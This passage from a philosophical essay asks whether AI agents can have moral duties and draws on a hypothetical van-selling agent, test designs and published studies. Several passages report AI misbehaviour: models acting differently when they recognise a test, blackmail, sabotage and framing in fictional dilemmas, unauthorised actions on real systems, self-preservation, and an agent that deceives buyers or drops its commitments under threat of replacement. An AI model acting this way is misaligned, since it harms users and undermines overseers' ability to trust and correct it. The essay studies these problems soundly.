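Véliz objects that tornadoes also operate without human help but are not agents. This works against treating autonomy alone as enough for agency, but a tornado does not learn, so it fails the full test. She also objects that identifying a moral agent cannot be separated from evaluating it as responsible, because being a moral agent means being responsible for one's moral actions. Semler's example of a girl who punches a classmate counts against this if the girl does wrong without being fully responsible.

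However, the pump is less like the girl than Floridi and Sanders's argument requires. She can learn that hitting is wrong and stop for that reason. The pump has no representation of the four-hour limit, so the limit cannot guide it. The proposed forms of censure show the same difference, because people do all of these things to faulty equipment without demanding anything of it. Floridi and Sanders compare re-engineering a program to building higher river banks to prevent a flood. They also suggest that a program's specification could include parts of a professional code of ethics for computing, but a specification is like the standard that a clock ought to keep time. Their test is a reasonable way to find out which machine is causing harm, but it does not show that the machine has duties to anyone.

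In *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, Coeckelbergh (2009) agrees with Floridi and Sanders that people should stop trying to look inside machines, but thinks they still claim to know the inner reality, in terms of system states instead of mental states. He adds that "system" is a human concept for things that humans assemble, so their approach depends more on a human viewpoint than they suppose. In ordinary life, people go by appearances when they see someone as a moral agent and hold that person responsible. He therefore proposes ascribing "virtual" agency and responsibility to machines to the extent that they appear to have the relevant human features. In 2009 he thought that no robot yet appeared to be a moral agent, so users and designers should take the blame.

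A language model that apologises and talks about its promises comes much closer to that appearance. This is a problem for Coeckelbergh's proposal as an account of duties. If the company made the van agent write in clipped, mechanical sentences, it would seem less like an agent, but that should not weaken the buyer's claim to have the van held. A system's appearance can explain why people treat it as an agent, but whether it can owe them anything must depend on more than that.

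### Beliefs and desires that cause behaviour

On the account that Coeckelbergh calls standard, an entity acts when a mental state such as a desire or an intention causes what it does, so a cat can be an agent but a plant cannot. The entity doesn't need to be free or rational. This standard is more useful than the previous one for thinking about duties, because a requirement guides an agent through its beliefs and goals, and the pump has neither in any useful sense.

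*Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) builds on this account. List says that a system has free will if it acts on beliefs and desires, has more than one course of action open to it, and controls what it does, meaning that its beliefs and desires make the difference to its actions. Sleepwalkers don't qualify because they lack this control. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, he would judge whether a system meets these conditions by whether viewing it as meeting them explains its behaviour well. The second condition goes beyond the standard account, though List does not think it requires the underlying algorithm to be random.

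Whether a system is an agent depends largely on what a belief is. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) begins with dispositional theories. In Robert Stalnaker's well-known version, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if the belief were true. A system that has a goal and acts on stored information about the world can meet these definitions. *AI Wellbeing* surveys theories that require progressively more of a system's internal structure and concludes that almost all of them suggest that language-model agents can have beliefs and desires. However, some dispositional theories also require dispositions to have conscious experiences, and these theories are much harder for a machine to satisfy.

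In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) argues for a similar conclusion from functionalism, the view that what makes something a mental state is its causal role. The belief that it is raining, for instance, typically results from seeing rain and leads people who want to stay dry to take an umbrella. If a state inside a computer has the same role, it is the same kind of mental state, whatever the computer is made of. Critics reply that language models only predict the next piece of text. Sekatskaya answers that this confuses the training objective with the mechanism that achieves it, since the best way to predict text about the world may be to build an internal model of the world. Similarly, evolution selected human brains for reproduction, yet they came to understand arithmetic.

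Sekatskaya's evidence comes partly from interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model. She cites a 2026 finding by Gurnee and colleagues that Claude models have an internal workspace, called J-space. The models use it for complex problems but not for routine grammar and associations, and its contents affect the output before the model has written anything. Sekatskaya calls this process functionally analogous to deliberation. The finding is better evidence for beliefs than for desires, because a system can use information about a brake fault without wanting anything. She regards the question of desires as more complex, and she admits that nobody yet knows how similar the models' internal states are to human thought.

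She thinks current models meet only part of what agency requires. Most act only when asked, though developers are changing this by running them continuously. They also need memories and dispositions that last from one conversation to the next. Her first requirement is self-preservation, which she thinks current models already show to some degree. But self-preservation seems unnecessary for having duties, since a woman who no longer cares whether she lives still has to return a bicycle she has borrowed.

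Attributing beliefs and goals to a particular model is difficult. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) contrasts models with animals, whose drives people can usually guess. A dog probably wants the food on the table, but people can't assume anything like that about a model. In pure conversation, there is also no clear distinction between what a model says and what it does, so if it asserts one thing and then its opposite, it is unclear which it believes.

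Beliefs and desires are easier to attribute to a system that uses tools, because testers can compare what it does with what it writes. If the van agent writes "I've reserved it for you" but leaves the advert up and keeps inviting offers, its conduct is evidence against what it wrote. Testers can also run the same sale many times and change one thing on each run, such as whether the agent's notes record a buyer's visit or whether its goal is a quick sale or a high price. If its conduct changes as a seller's would with those beliefs and that goal, the notes and the goal function as beliefs and desires. A few successes would prove little, because models are trained on many descriptions of people selling cars. Testers would need to use unfamiliar cases and check what the agent does with the advert and the calendar as well as what it writes.

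### Sampling and choosing

Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that none of this amounts to the agency that morality requires.

1. Only an agent that can commit itself to something can be morally responsible.
2. To commit itself, an agent needs intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to attribute its actions to itself.
3. Agency of this kind is the free will that responsibility requires.
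4. Transformer-based systems, which include most large language models, lack both capacities and therefore lack this free will.
5. So they are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

"Intentionality" here means being about something. A person who thinks "There is a dog in the yard" has a thought about a dog that means something to her. This is intrinsic intentionality, and if there is no dog, she is mistaken. A thermometer that shows 22°C has only derived intentionality, since its reading is about the temperature only because of the people who made the thermometer and use it. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty rather than mistaken. Similarly, a woman who intends to keep a promise understands the future act as something she has committed herself to, and can later recognise that she has failed. A person who knocks over a vase during a seizure has not committed herself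 to knocking it over.

Keshet bases the fourth premise on how language models work. A model produces text one token, or small piece of text, at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software then selects one, usually with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. Keshet says this may look like choosing between alternatives but is only a random draw. He says the same of models that write out their reasoning first, since they produce the reasoning in the same way and then select between candidate answers by likelihood, consistency or an external score.

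He is right about the draw. Suppose the buyer asks about the brakes, and the model has a 90% chance of admitting the fault and a 10% chance of evading the question. If it evades the question because of an unlucky draw, the draw was not a decision to deceive her. But engineers can remove the randomness by always selecting the most likely token. The model would then give the same answer every time, and we still wouldn't know whether it had deliberated. Any deliberation would have to happen in the computation that produces the 90%. If that figure falls to 5% when the owner tells the agent to keep quiet, the instruction has had an effect before any sampling. In a model that reasons first, each token also becomes part of the input for later ones, so a consideration it writes down early can change its answer.

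Describing the sampling mechanism therefore does not rule out deliberation at a higher level. List quotes Dennett to make the general point. Dennett describes a human being as about a hundred trillion cells, each a mindless mechanism. If mindless parts ruled out choice, people would never choose anything. This reply answers an objection, but it is not evidence that language models deliberate, since a pocket calculator also has mindless parts. Keshet can still say that nobody has shown that a model recognises a reason as a reason. Researchers have to investigate this separately for each model.

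His supporting claim that training does not use sampling and that models learn only from text written by people is also too broad. It describes the first stage of training, but developers now also use reinforcement learning on answers that the models themselves have sampled, so a model's own outputs and their results help shape its later behavior.

The second premise raises a different difficulty. Keshet does not say what intrinsic intentionality consists in and allows that it may be physical, so he needs a way to tell which physical systems have it. He appeals to the problem of grounding, which is that a system trained only on text connects words to other words and never to things. He argues that adding images and sound has not solved this, because such models often rely on text and describe things that are not there. These failures are evidence of poor perception, but people also misperceive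 things without their thoughts losing all meaning.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a 2026 overview, discusses Grindrod, who applies Ruth Millikan's theory of language to large language models. On his view, a model's words are about the world because the model produces them by using a mapping between its internal states and things outside it. The overview replies that even if this is true, it does not show that the model has mental states, because the theory leaves open whether the model uses the mapping intentionally. So the van agent's sentence "The brakes are worn" might be about the brakes without the agent having any thoughts about them.

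Self-attribution is easier to test, at least in part. In some runs, testers could give the van agent notes saying that it had promised to hold the van. In others, the notes would say that a previous agent had made the promise and that the promise had since lapsed. An agent that keeps track of its own acts should treat the two cases differently, both when someone asks about promises and when a better offer arrives. Keshet would probably answer that passing this test shows only behaviour that resembles commitment, because the agent still has no standpoint of its own. But if no behaviour or internal mechanism could reveal that standpoint, his fourth premise is as hard to confirm as to refute.

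His conclusion is also about responsibility, and an entity may need less to have duties than to be responsible. The conclusion affects some duties more than others. To promise is to commit oneself, so if the van agent cannot commit itself, Tuesday's message was not a promise. But people have a duty not to deceive even if they never agreed to be honest. To have that duty, the agent would need to be able to believe something and try to make the buyer believe otherwise, which are abilities that the belief-and-desire account covers.

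### Goals of one's own

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, deny that current AI systems have even basic agency. They contrast these systems with a bacterium, which continually adjusts to its surroundings to survive. A machine-learning system, they say, pursues objectives that somebody else programmed and cannot adapt beyond its training. They reuse Floridi and Sanders's three criteria but read them much more strictly, requiring a system to engage with its environment in pursuit of its own aims.

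The bacterium is an awkward example because, like the van agent, it did not choose its goal, which in its case is survival. The claim that models cannot adapt is also less true of an agent that keeps notes, looks things up and changes its plan when a buyer cancels, although its underlying model may stay fixed. The remaining difference is that a bacterium's activity keeps it alive. This may matter for whether it has interests, but it is not obvious why only things that keep themselves alive could act.

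Formosa and colleagues have a better case about full autonomy. They think it requires an agent to set its own goals, choose from a decent range of worthwhile options, and reflect critically on its values and revise them. They borrow Joseph Raz's example of a man trapped in a pit who can choose only whether to drink his last drop of water now or later, and so has a choice but is not directing his own life. They argue that current AI systems resemble people who grew up under severe oppression, because others imposed the systems' values through training and the systems cannot critically revise them.

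Most current AI systems probably lack full autonomy, but so do some people who still have duties, such as Mele's brainwashed Beth. The man in the pit also lacks it, yet he would have a duty not to push a second prisoner under a falling rock. Full autonomy matters more for how far others should respect someone's decisions about their own life than for whether that person has duties.

### What to check in the van agent

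The van agent passes Floridi and Sanders's test based on what the buyer can observe. It answers her, sends reminders on its own schedule, and changes how it haggles after losing a sale. An engineer at the company might see a fixed model reading a growing file of notes and conclude that it is not an agent. The buyer does not need to settle that disagreement, since passing the test would show only that the van agent can be a source of good and harm.

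The belief-and-desire account suggests a more useful test. If an agent has agreed to hold an item for one buyer until Friday, and a second buyer offers £500 more on Thursday, testers could copy the agent and change only the end date in the copy's notes, from Friday to Wednesday. If the copy accepts the offer and the original turns it down, the recorded end date made the difference. The same result across many varied sales would be good evidence that the agent acts on what it takes to be true and aims to keep to the arrangement. If both accept, the record had no effect on that decision, even if the agent's messages to the first buyer were warm.

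## Checking whether a system responds to reasons

An agent can act on accurate beliefs without considering what it owes anyone. A burglar does this when he watches a house to learn when the family goes out, then breaks in while they are away. For a duty to guide an agent, the agent must also treat some facts, such as the fact that the jewellery belongs to somebody else, as reasons against what it would otherwise do. Reasons-responsiveness is the capacity to notice such facts, treat them as reasons, and act differently when the facts are different. The burglar probably has this capacity but isn't using it.

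### Recognising a reason and reacting to it

Fischer and Ravizza hold that people are responsible for an act only if the mechanism that produced it is their own. They also ask how well that mechanism must respond to reasons. In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of *Responsibility and Control*, they distinguish recognising a reason from reacting to it, which means choosing in line with it. A smoker who knows he should stop but lights another cigarette has recognised a reason without reacting to it.

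To grade a mechanism such as ordinary deliberation, they hold it fixed and consider what the agent would do in other situations where there is sufficient reason to act differently.

- A mechanism is strongly responsive if the agent would recognise any sufficient reason to act differently and would act on it.
- It is weakly responsive if the agent would act on such a reason in at least one possible situation.
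- It is moderately responsive if the agent would recognise reasons, some of them moral, in a pattern that makes sense to an observer who knows the agent's beliefs and values, and would act on a sufficient reason in at least one possible situation.

Fischer and Ravizza think responsibility requires moderate responsiveness to reasons. Requiring strong responsiveness would let anyone who knowingly did wrong escape responsibility. Weak responsiveness is not enough, because someone who would return a lost wallet only if it contained a photograph of a lighthouse would meet that standard, though he hardly grasps why people should return wallets.

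Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, illustrate the required pattern with Eric, who is considering buying a $1,000 ticket to the Super Bowl. He counts the price as a reason not to buy. If he would not also count $1,001 or $5,000 as a reason, he has missed the significance of the price. The standard for reacting to reasons is much lower. Marcia has promised to collect a friend from the airport, but she is depressed and stays at home. She knows she is letting him down, and she would get up if her flat were on fire. That one situation is enough to make her responsible to some degree. Thomas, who breaks the same promise to watch a favourite film, deserves more blame. Coates and Swenson hold that an agent is more reactive, and so more responsible, the less her situation would have to change for her to do what she had reason to do.

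Responding to a reason in only one possible situation may not be enough. *Revising Reasons Reactivity* (2014) discusses a counterexample by Mele. Coates and Swenson mention Michael McKenna's proposal to require more than one situation, but not a broad pattern.

These grades are about responsibility, but the difference between recognising and reacting matters for duties too. If only strongly responsive agents had duties, nobody could knowingly break one, because an agent that ignored a sufficient reason to keep a duty would not be strongly responsive and so would not have had the duty. But no duty could guide an agent that never recognised moral reasons or never reacted to them. The moderate grade is therefore a sensible standard for duties as well, perhaps with McKenna's amendment. Sekatskaya is probably right that current reasoning models are weakly responsive, but a system could reach that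 grade by doing the right thing in one situation out of thousands.

Holding an AI system's mechanism fixed means keeping the same model, surrounding software and settings. An owner's order could count as part of the mechanism or as one of the considerations the mechanism handles. The second seems better, because the model processes the order as text along with its other input, and we wouldn't count an employee's boss as part of her mind either.

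### Noticing, weighing and changing course

Semler divides responsiveness to moral reasons into three capacities. An agent must be sensitive to morally relevant facts, recognise them as reasons, and have what she calls regulative control, meaning it would have decided differently if the reasons had been different.

Semler illustrates the first two capacities with Aleks, who can take a short path home that would injure a bystander or a longer one that would hurt nobody. If he is sensitive to moral considerations, he notices that the injury is morally significant. If he recognises moral reasons, he also counts it against the short path. A person can have the second capacity but be poor at the first, for example if he knows that causing pain is a reason against an act but misreads faces and fails to see that someone is in pain. Semler illustrates control with a woman who is dividing money between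 two people. She has control if she would have divided the money differently on learning that one of them had stolen from the other.

Separating these capacities helps show where an agent fails. An agent that overlooks a fact may need only better information, but one that registers the fact and gives it no weight has a deeper problem. Semler also requires more control than Fischer and Ravizza do, since her agent must weigh competing reasons and adapt, not just react once. She thinks a system could do all this without feeling anything, which Véliz denies.

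### Acting from a principle

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges inexperienced customers the same price as everyone else. If the shopkeeper does this only because a reputation for honesty is good for trade, he acts in accordance with duty but not from duty, and Kant gives him no moral credit. He still has a duty to charge fairly.

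The American philosopher John Rawls applied the same distinction to politics. In *Political Liberalism* he counts people as full and equal members of society if they have a conception of what is good for them and a sense of justice, which is the capacity to understand principles of justice, apply them, and normally be moved to act because of them and not merely in accordance with them. Rawls contrasts a society of such people with a truce, or modus vivendi. In a truce, a religious minority might support toleration while it is weak and abandon it once it becomes the majority.

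Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue that a machine without feelings could have a sense of justice. On their reading, Rawls objects to strategic compliance because it is fragile, not because it lacks feeling. Their test is whether an agent would stick to its principles across the full range of circumstances, including those in which it would gain by dropping them. They don't think today's systems have a robust enough sense of justice, and they doubt that a language model by itself ever will, but they see no barrier in principle to a machine having one.

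Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also think that testers could check such a commitment more directly in machines than in people. Testers can put copies of an AI system through the same vote repeatedly, sometimes in the majority and sometimes in the minority, with no memory of earlier rounds, which nobody can do with a person. Testers may also be able to alter a model's internal states to find out whether a principle contributed to a decision. Kant thought that people can never be certain of their own motives, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar conclude that it would be unfair to demand proof of motive from a machine.

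A critic can reply that a system may conform to a rule even under pressure without responding to the reasons for it. A speed limiter holds a lorry to 56 miles per hour however late the driver is, but it does not act from respect for the law. The objection is awkward for Howells-Whitaker and Lazar because one mechanism they suggest is software that intercepts an agent's forbidden actions before it carries them out. An agent behind such a filter might try to deceive every buyer and never succeed. Its conduct would withstand any temptation, but only because the filter blocked its attempts.

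Acting from a principle includes knowing when it no longer applies. A seller who acts from a promise to hold a van stops holding it once the buyer says she has found another, but the limiter slows the lorry even on a private test track, where the speed limit doesn't apply. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar require an agent to understand and apply its principles, so the limiter would fail their standard too.

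A system could still keep and drop its principles when it should without caring about any of them. That may be a good reason not to praise it, but it is a weaker reason to deny that it has duties. The argument from guidance requires that a duty be able to affect what its bearer does. If a consideration reliably affects what an agent does through the agent's own decision-making, rather than through external constraints, it seems to be guiding the agent.

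### A test with paired cases

Testers can change one morally relevant fact in a case and see whether the system's decision changes. They can then go back to the original case, change only the wording, and check the decision again. If the system responds to reasons, its decision should change often when the fact changes and rarely when only the wording does.

Suppose three AI agents handle repairs for landlords, and each can send a plumber today or book a visit for next week. Testers write 100 requests from healthy adults whose heating has failed in mild weather, and experienced housing staff agree that all of them can wait. The testers then write two variants of each request. One adds that a three-week-old baby lives in the flat, and the staff agree that a plumber should go today. The other changes only the wording, from "the heating has failed" to "the radiators are cold".

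| Agent | Decisions that change when there is a baby | Decisions that change when only the wording differs |
|---|---|---|
| A | 84 of 100 | 6 of 100 |
| B | 38 of 100 | 33 of 100 |
| C | 2 of 100 | 1 of 100 |

Agent A responds to the baby. Agent B would look fairly responsive if we tested only the baby variants, but rewording changes its decisions almost as often. Suppose 18 of its decisions changed under both variants, 20 only with the baby and 15 only with the rewording. If the baby made no more difference than the rewording, the 35 decisions that changed under just one variant would split about evenly, and chance would often produce a split as uneven as 20 to 15. These results are therefore no real evidence that agent B responds to the baby. Agent C is very consistent, but only because it books nearly everyone in for next week.

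The testers should also rerun the original requests unchanged, because a model that samples its answers may change its decision for no reason. If five of agent A's decisions change on a rerun, the six changes seen with the new wording are mostly noise. Changing a fact that should not matter, such as the tenant's surname, is also a useful test.

The testers can check whether agent A's concern for babies holds under pressure, that is, when acting on it would set back goals the agent is pursuing. Without added pressure, the agent sends a same-day plumber to 86 of the 100 flats with babies, including two that would have had one anyway. When its instructions add that the landlord wants fewer same-day visits, the number falls to 80. When they add that the landlord will replace the agent after one more such visit, it falls to 31. The agent's concern therefore survives mild pressure but usually fails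 under the threat of replacement. The pressure must not itself justify waiting, as it might if the only plumber were already dealing with a gas leak.

### Recognised tests and familiar cases

A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar acknowledge this problem and cite Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) on how such awareness changes what models do. Anthropic has studied this awareness in its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, in work that the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* calls influential. Tests of whether a model keeps a commitment when doing so means giving something up are especially vulnerable, because a situation in which one lie would bring an enormous reward looks contrived. Testers can make the cases less dramatic, mix them in with ordinary work, and examine the model's internals for signs that it has recognised them.

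A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test is more like Kant's shopkeeper than like the speed limiter, because it must be able to identify which decision the testers would approve of. This is evidence that it recognises what people count as a reason, but not that it reacts to such reasons when it doesn't detect a test.

If developers trained agent A on thousands of repair requests that mention babies, the word "baby" might trigger a same-day visit whatever else the tenant wrote. To check for this, the testers could give the same reason in less familiar words, by writing that the tenant came home from the maternity ward on Sunday. They could also keep the word but remove the reason to hurry, by writing that the baby is staying with its grandparents until next week. A responsive agent should then go back to booking a later visit.

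### Same facts, different words

Current evidence comes mostly from experiments that vary one of these things at a time. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compares models with people. In the first study described in an earlier version, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 answered 22 dilemmas that the researchers also put to a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models were more altruistic than the people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. In moral dilemmas, the models favoured inaction more strongly than the people did.

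In a second study, with 490 participants, Cheung and colleagues found the same preference for inaction in the models, along with a tendency to answer "no" that people did not share. GPT-4o was the one exception. If a model answers "no" to both "Should she report the theft?" and "Should she keep quiet about the theft?", its advice depends on how the question is worded and not on the theft. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that both biases persisted in more realistic dilemmas.

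The "no" bias is much stronger evidence against responsiveness to reasons than the preference for inaction is. Many philosophers think doing harm is worse than allowing it, so a model that favours inaction may be overweighting a real consideration. But no serious view of ethics gives weight to whether the correct answer is "no".

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' judgements were highly sensitive to changes as slight as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgements do not stand, because the way researchers presented the options distorted the results. Xu, Zhu and Yan varied facts instead of wording. They ran 50,400 trials on nine models, using four dilemmas about people with different protected attributes (characteristics such as race and sex). Every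 model showed significant biases, although the preferred groups differed between models and dilemmas. These models do respond to facts about the people involved, but some of those facts should usually make no difference.

The systems in Cheung and colleagues' first study are now several generations old, so newer systems may not have exactly the same biases. But someone who asks each question in only one form still cannot tell agent A from agent B.

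### Ladders of better outcomes

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, extended the paired test to ladders of seven statements. They started with statements describing outcomes and identified what made each outcome better or worse. They then used a model to help write three weaker and three stronger versions of each statement. A ladder about wildlife, for example, might run from protecting one pond to protecting a whole river system. They checked the ladders and kept 100.

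The researchers then compared every step with the same 30 statements from outside the ladder, asking the model 20 times in each case which outcome it preferred. Let *p₁* be how often the model chooses the lowest step over a particular outside statement, and *p₇* how often it chooses the highest. A coherent model should satisfy

*p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ p₃ ≤ p₄ ≤ p₅ ≤ p₆ ≤ p₇*

because adding more of what makes an outcome good should not make the model less likely to choose it. If it chooses the fourth step 50% of the time and the fifth 48% of the time, that curve fails.

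Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5% of curves passed. The lowest score was 10.1%, for a model that had received only the first stage of training, and the highest was 80.1%, for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on. When choosing between two steps of the same ladder, models picked the better one about 97% of the time, so the failures did not come from confusion about the ladders. The models ranked the steps correctly, but their other choices often did not follow that ranking.

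This standard is strict in one way, since a single small dip fails a whole curve. Under a less strict statistical test, 77.2% of curves showed a reliable upward trend. But the standard is also lenient in a way that matters more here, since a model that ignored the steps completely would pass with flat curves, which never fall. Opus 4.6 scored highest, but its curves were notably flat and, with reasoning on, it had the lowest share of reliable upward trends, at 58%. Some of its apparent coherence may therefore resemble agent C's. The flatness could also be reasonable if some outside statements were so much better or worse than the ladders that no step would change the outcome.

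Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning before answering helps more than size does. Reasoning raised the score of GPT-5.4 Nano, a small OpenAI model, from 25.3% to 58.2%, well above the 41.3% that the full-sized GPT-5.4 reached without it. But it lowered GLM-4.5's score from 79.5% to 70.7%. With reasoning on, the average score was 89% for outcomes about life and species but only 39% for those about personal freedom. A good result in one area, or with one setting, is therefore weak evidence about another.

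*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) finds that later and larger models in the Qwen family have more tightly clustered values, meaning that each model's values vary less. This doesn't show that the models respond to reasons, because the values of a model that gave the same answer whatever the facts would also vary little.

### Lessons that carry over

Training experiments come closer to testing whether a system follows a principle or reproduces a pattern. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent can pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs. After they trained it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant resisted the temptation, the rate fell only to 15%. It fell to about 3% when they used responses in which the assistant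 was also more likely to discuss its ethical reasons.

The researchers then trained the model on conversations less like the test, in which the user rather than the assistant faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice. About 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well on the fictional dilemmas as a set of test-like scenarios 28 times larger, and the resulting model did better on a broader audit. Training the model to behave well in test-like scenarios lowered its rate of misbehaviour on the test but did not improve its results on audits of other situations. Anyone who looked only at the original dilemmas could have mistaken that narrow fix for a general improvement.

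These results are encouraging about advice, but they don't prove that the model acts from ethical reasons. Training on advice may have produced a broad habit of behaving like a thoughtful assistant, with the particular reasons playing little part. The same experiments also showed a clear effect of an irrelevant detail. In the sabotage scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story was not called Claude, although the name has no bearing on whether to sabotage someone's research. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the model treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continues it as such stories usually go.

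Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that two models given the same training in how to behave can learn different values, depending on which documents about their intended values they were first trained on. So the behavior that developers reward does not determine which principle a model learns from it. To find out which one it learned, testers have to find cases in which the possible principles call for different acts.

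Researchers disagree about how often good training carries over to new situations. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, report better results. They had AI agents devise training methods against ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy, and the best methods also worked on a new benchmark, in longer conversations and on larger models. Both findings can be true, because the new tests still looked for the kinds of failure that the training had targeted. Claude models have also failed outside invented dilemmas, by acting without authorisation on real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment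 and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

The question of whether a model responds to reasons needs a separate answer for each kind of reason. A model may respond well to facts about physical danger and badly to facts about freedom or religion, just as a child may be able to have a duty not to hit people before she can have a duty to keep a secret. Such a model could be a candidate for some duties and not for others.

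### Asking about the brakes

Testing the van agent would require running many copies of it through many ordinary sales. In every sale, the owner instructs the agent not to mention brake faults. The agent's notes list a leaking brake line in half the sales and a worn pedal cover in the other half. If the agent usually warns buyers about the leak and says nothing about the cover, it notices the danger, counts it as a reason and acts on it despite the instruction. It would then meet this condition for a duty to tell the buyer.

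Suppose instead that the agent usually hides the leak but reveals it when the buyer mentions that she will be driving children over a mountain pass. This agent resembles Marcia, who would leave her flat for a fire but not for her friend. If its warnings also become more frequent in an understandable pattern as the danger grows, it is moderately responsive. Its silence towards other buyers is then no evidence that it lacks the duty, and if it meets the other conditions too, it has broken that duty.

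If the agent hides the leak from everyone, the testers should repeat the test without the owner's instruction. If it then warns every buyer, that would show that it recognises the danger but obeys the owner anyway. The testers would then have to make the danger worse to see whether any danger could make it refuse. If none could, the agent can only obey, and the duty to warn buyers falls to the owner and the company.

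The testers should also vary the buyer's question. An agent with a strong tendency to answer "no" would tell her the truth if she asked "Are the brakes sound?" and deceive her if she asked "Is anything wrong with the brakes?" The answer to the first question might keep her safe, but the agent would not have given it because she was in danger.

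## Checking whether a system understands norms

An agent may warn buyers about leaking brake lines only because its developers gave it a list of faults to mention, and it may be unable to deal with a fault that is not on the list. Someone who understands a norm can state it, apply it to new cases and grasp why it holds, but it is possible to have some of these abilities without the others. A parrot could learn to say that sellers must not deceive buyers about safety, but it could not apply the norm. A trainee salesman could apply it to every fault on his list without knowing why it matters. His manager does know why, so she can also deal with a fault that nobody listed.

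An agent cannot be guided by a duty that it can recite but cannot recognise when to apply. It is less clear that a duty-bearer must also understand why the norm holds. Semler imagines someone who follows a moral rulebook, gives each reason a weight and acts accordingly, but understands none of it. He might well have duties in the cases the book covers. But a norm such as "keep your promises" has exceptions that no book lists in full, and to recognise an unlisted exception he would need some idea of what promises are for.

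### Six abilities

Semler adopts a more precise standard, which the philosopher Alison Hills set out in 2009. Under it, someone who understands why a claim is true has six abilities. Suppose the claim is that it would be wrong for the van agent to tell the buyer that the brakes are sound. The explanation is that she will rely on the answer when deciding whether to drive the van, so a false answer would expose her to a danger she has not accepted.

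| Ability | What the van agent would have to do |
|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation | Hear from the buyer's brother why the brakes matter to her, then say whether his point still holds if she plans to replace them before driving |
| Explain the claim in one's own words | Tell the owner why it will not hide the fault, without reciting the consumer law |
| Draw the conclusion from the explanation | Learn only that she will rely on its answer and that a false one would endanger her, and conclude that it must not give one |
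| Draw a similar conclusion from a similar explanation | Learn that a tenant will decide from its answer whether to sleep beside a faulty gas heater, and conclude that it must not call the heater safe |
| Give the right explanation for the claim | Learn that calling the brakes sound would be wrong, and pick out her reliance and the danger, not the owner's reputation |
| Give the right explanation for a similar claim | Learn that calling the heater safe would be wrong, and explain this by the tenant's reliance and the danger from the gas |

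The abilities that involve similar cases are the most useful to test in a machine, because a language model's training text includes far more about dishonest car dealers than about most other situations. Testers should also include near misses, such as a buyer who is a scrap dealer and will tow the van away and crush it the same day. A false answer about the brakes would still be a lie, but it would not put her in danger on the road. An agent that says the lie is wrong because it risks a crash has matched a familiar case without identifying what is wrong in this one.

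The philosopher Paulina Sliwa objects that accounts like this one confuse understanding with the ability to put it into words. People sometimes just know that an act is wrong, and in her view moral understanding consists in knowing right from wrong. This is plausible for a shopkeeper who would never cheat a customer but can't say why. Language models, by contrast, can produce a fluent explanation of almost anything, so their explanations are weaker evidence of understanding than a person's would be, and how they handle unfamiliar cases is better evidence.

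### Telling moral norms from conventions

To understand that deceiving a buyer is morally wrong, an agent needs the concept of moral wrongness. For Semler, having a concept roughly means being able to use it appropriately and accurately, and she suggests that this use may also have to be systematic. Anyone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. Similarly, an agent that can judge it wrong for a seller to deceive a buyer should be able to judge it wrong for a buyer to deceive a seller, for instance by paying with a cheque the buyer knows will bounce.

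Semler adds that, plausibly, anyone with moral concepts can tell moral norms from conventional ones. Psychologists have a well-known test for this, which they first used on children. As *Psychopaths and blame* describes it, the tester names a wrongful act and asks whether it would be acceptable if someone in authority allowed it. Children as young as three say that a teacher can make it acceptable to talk in class but not to pull someone's hair.

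The distinction matters for the van agent because its owner has some authority over it. He can release it from a rule that it must answer every message within an hour. If the agent treats hiding a leaking brake line as something he can also make acceptable, it has mistaken a moral norm for a house rule.

In 1995 the psychologist James Blair reported giving the test to a small group of psychopaths, who did not draw the distinction reliably. They tended to say that none of the acts would be acceptable, no matter who allowed them. A popular explanation is that psychopaths lack empathy, and so do not see a victim's suffering as a reason that holds whatever the authorities say. But a person who wanted to seem reformed would give the same strict answers, so these answers are weak evidence about what the psychopaths understood.

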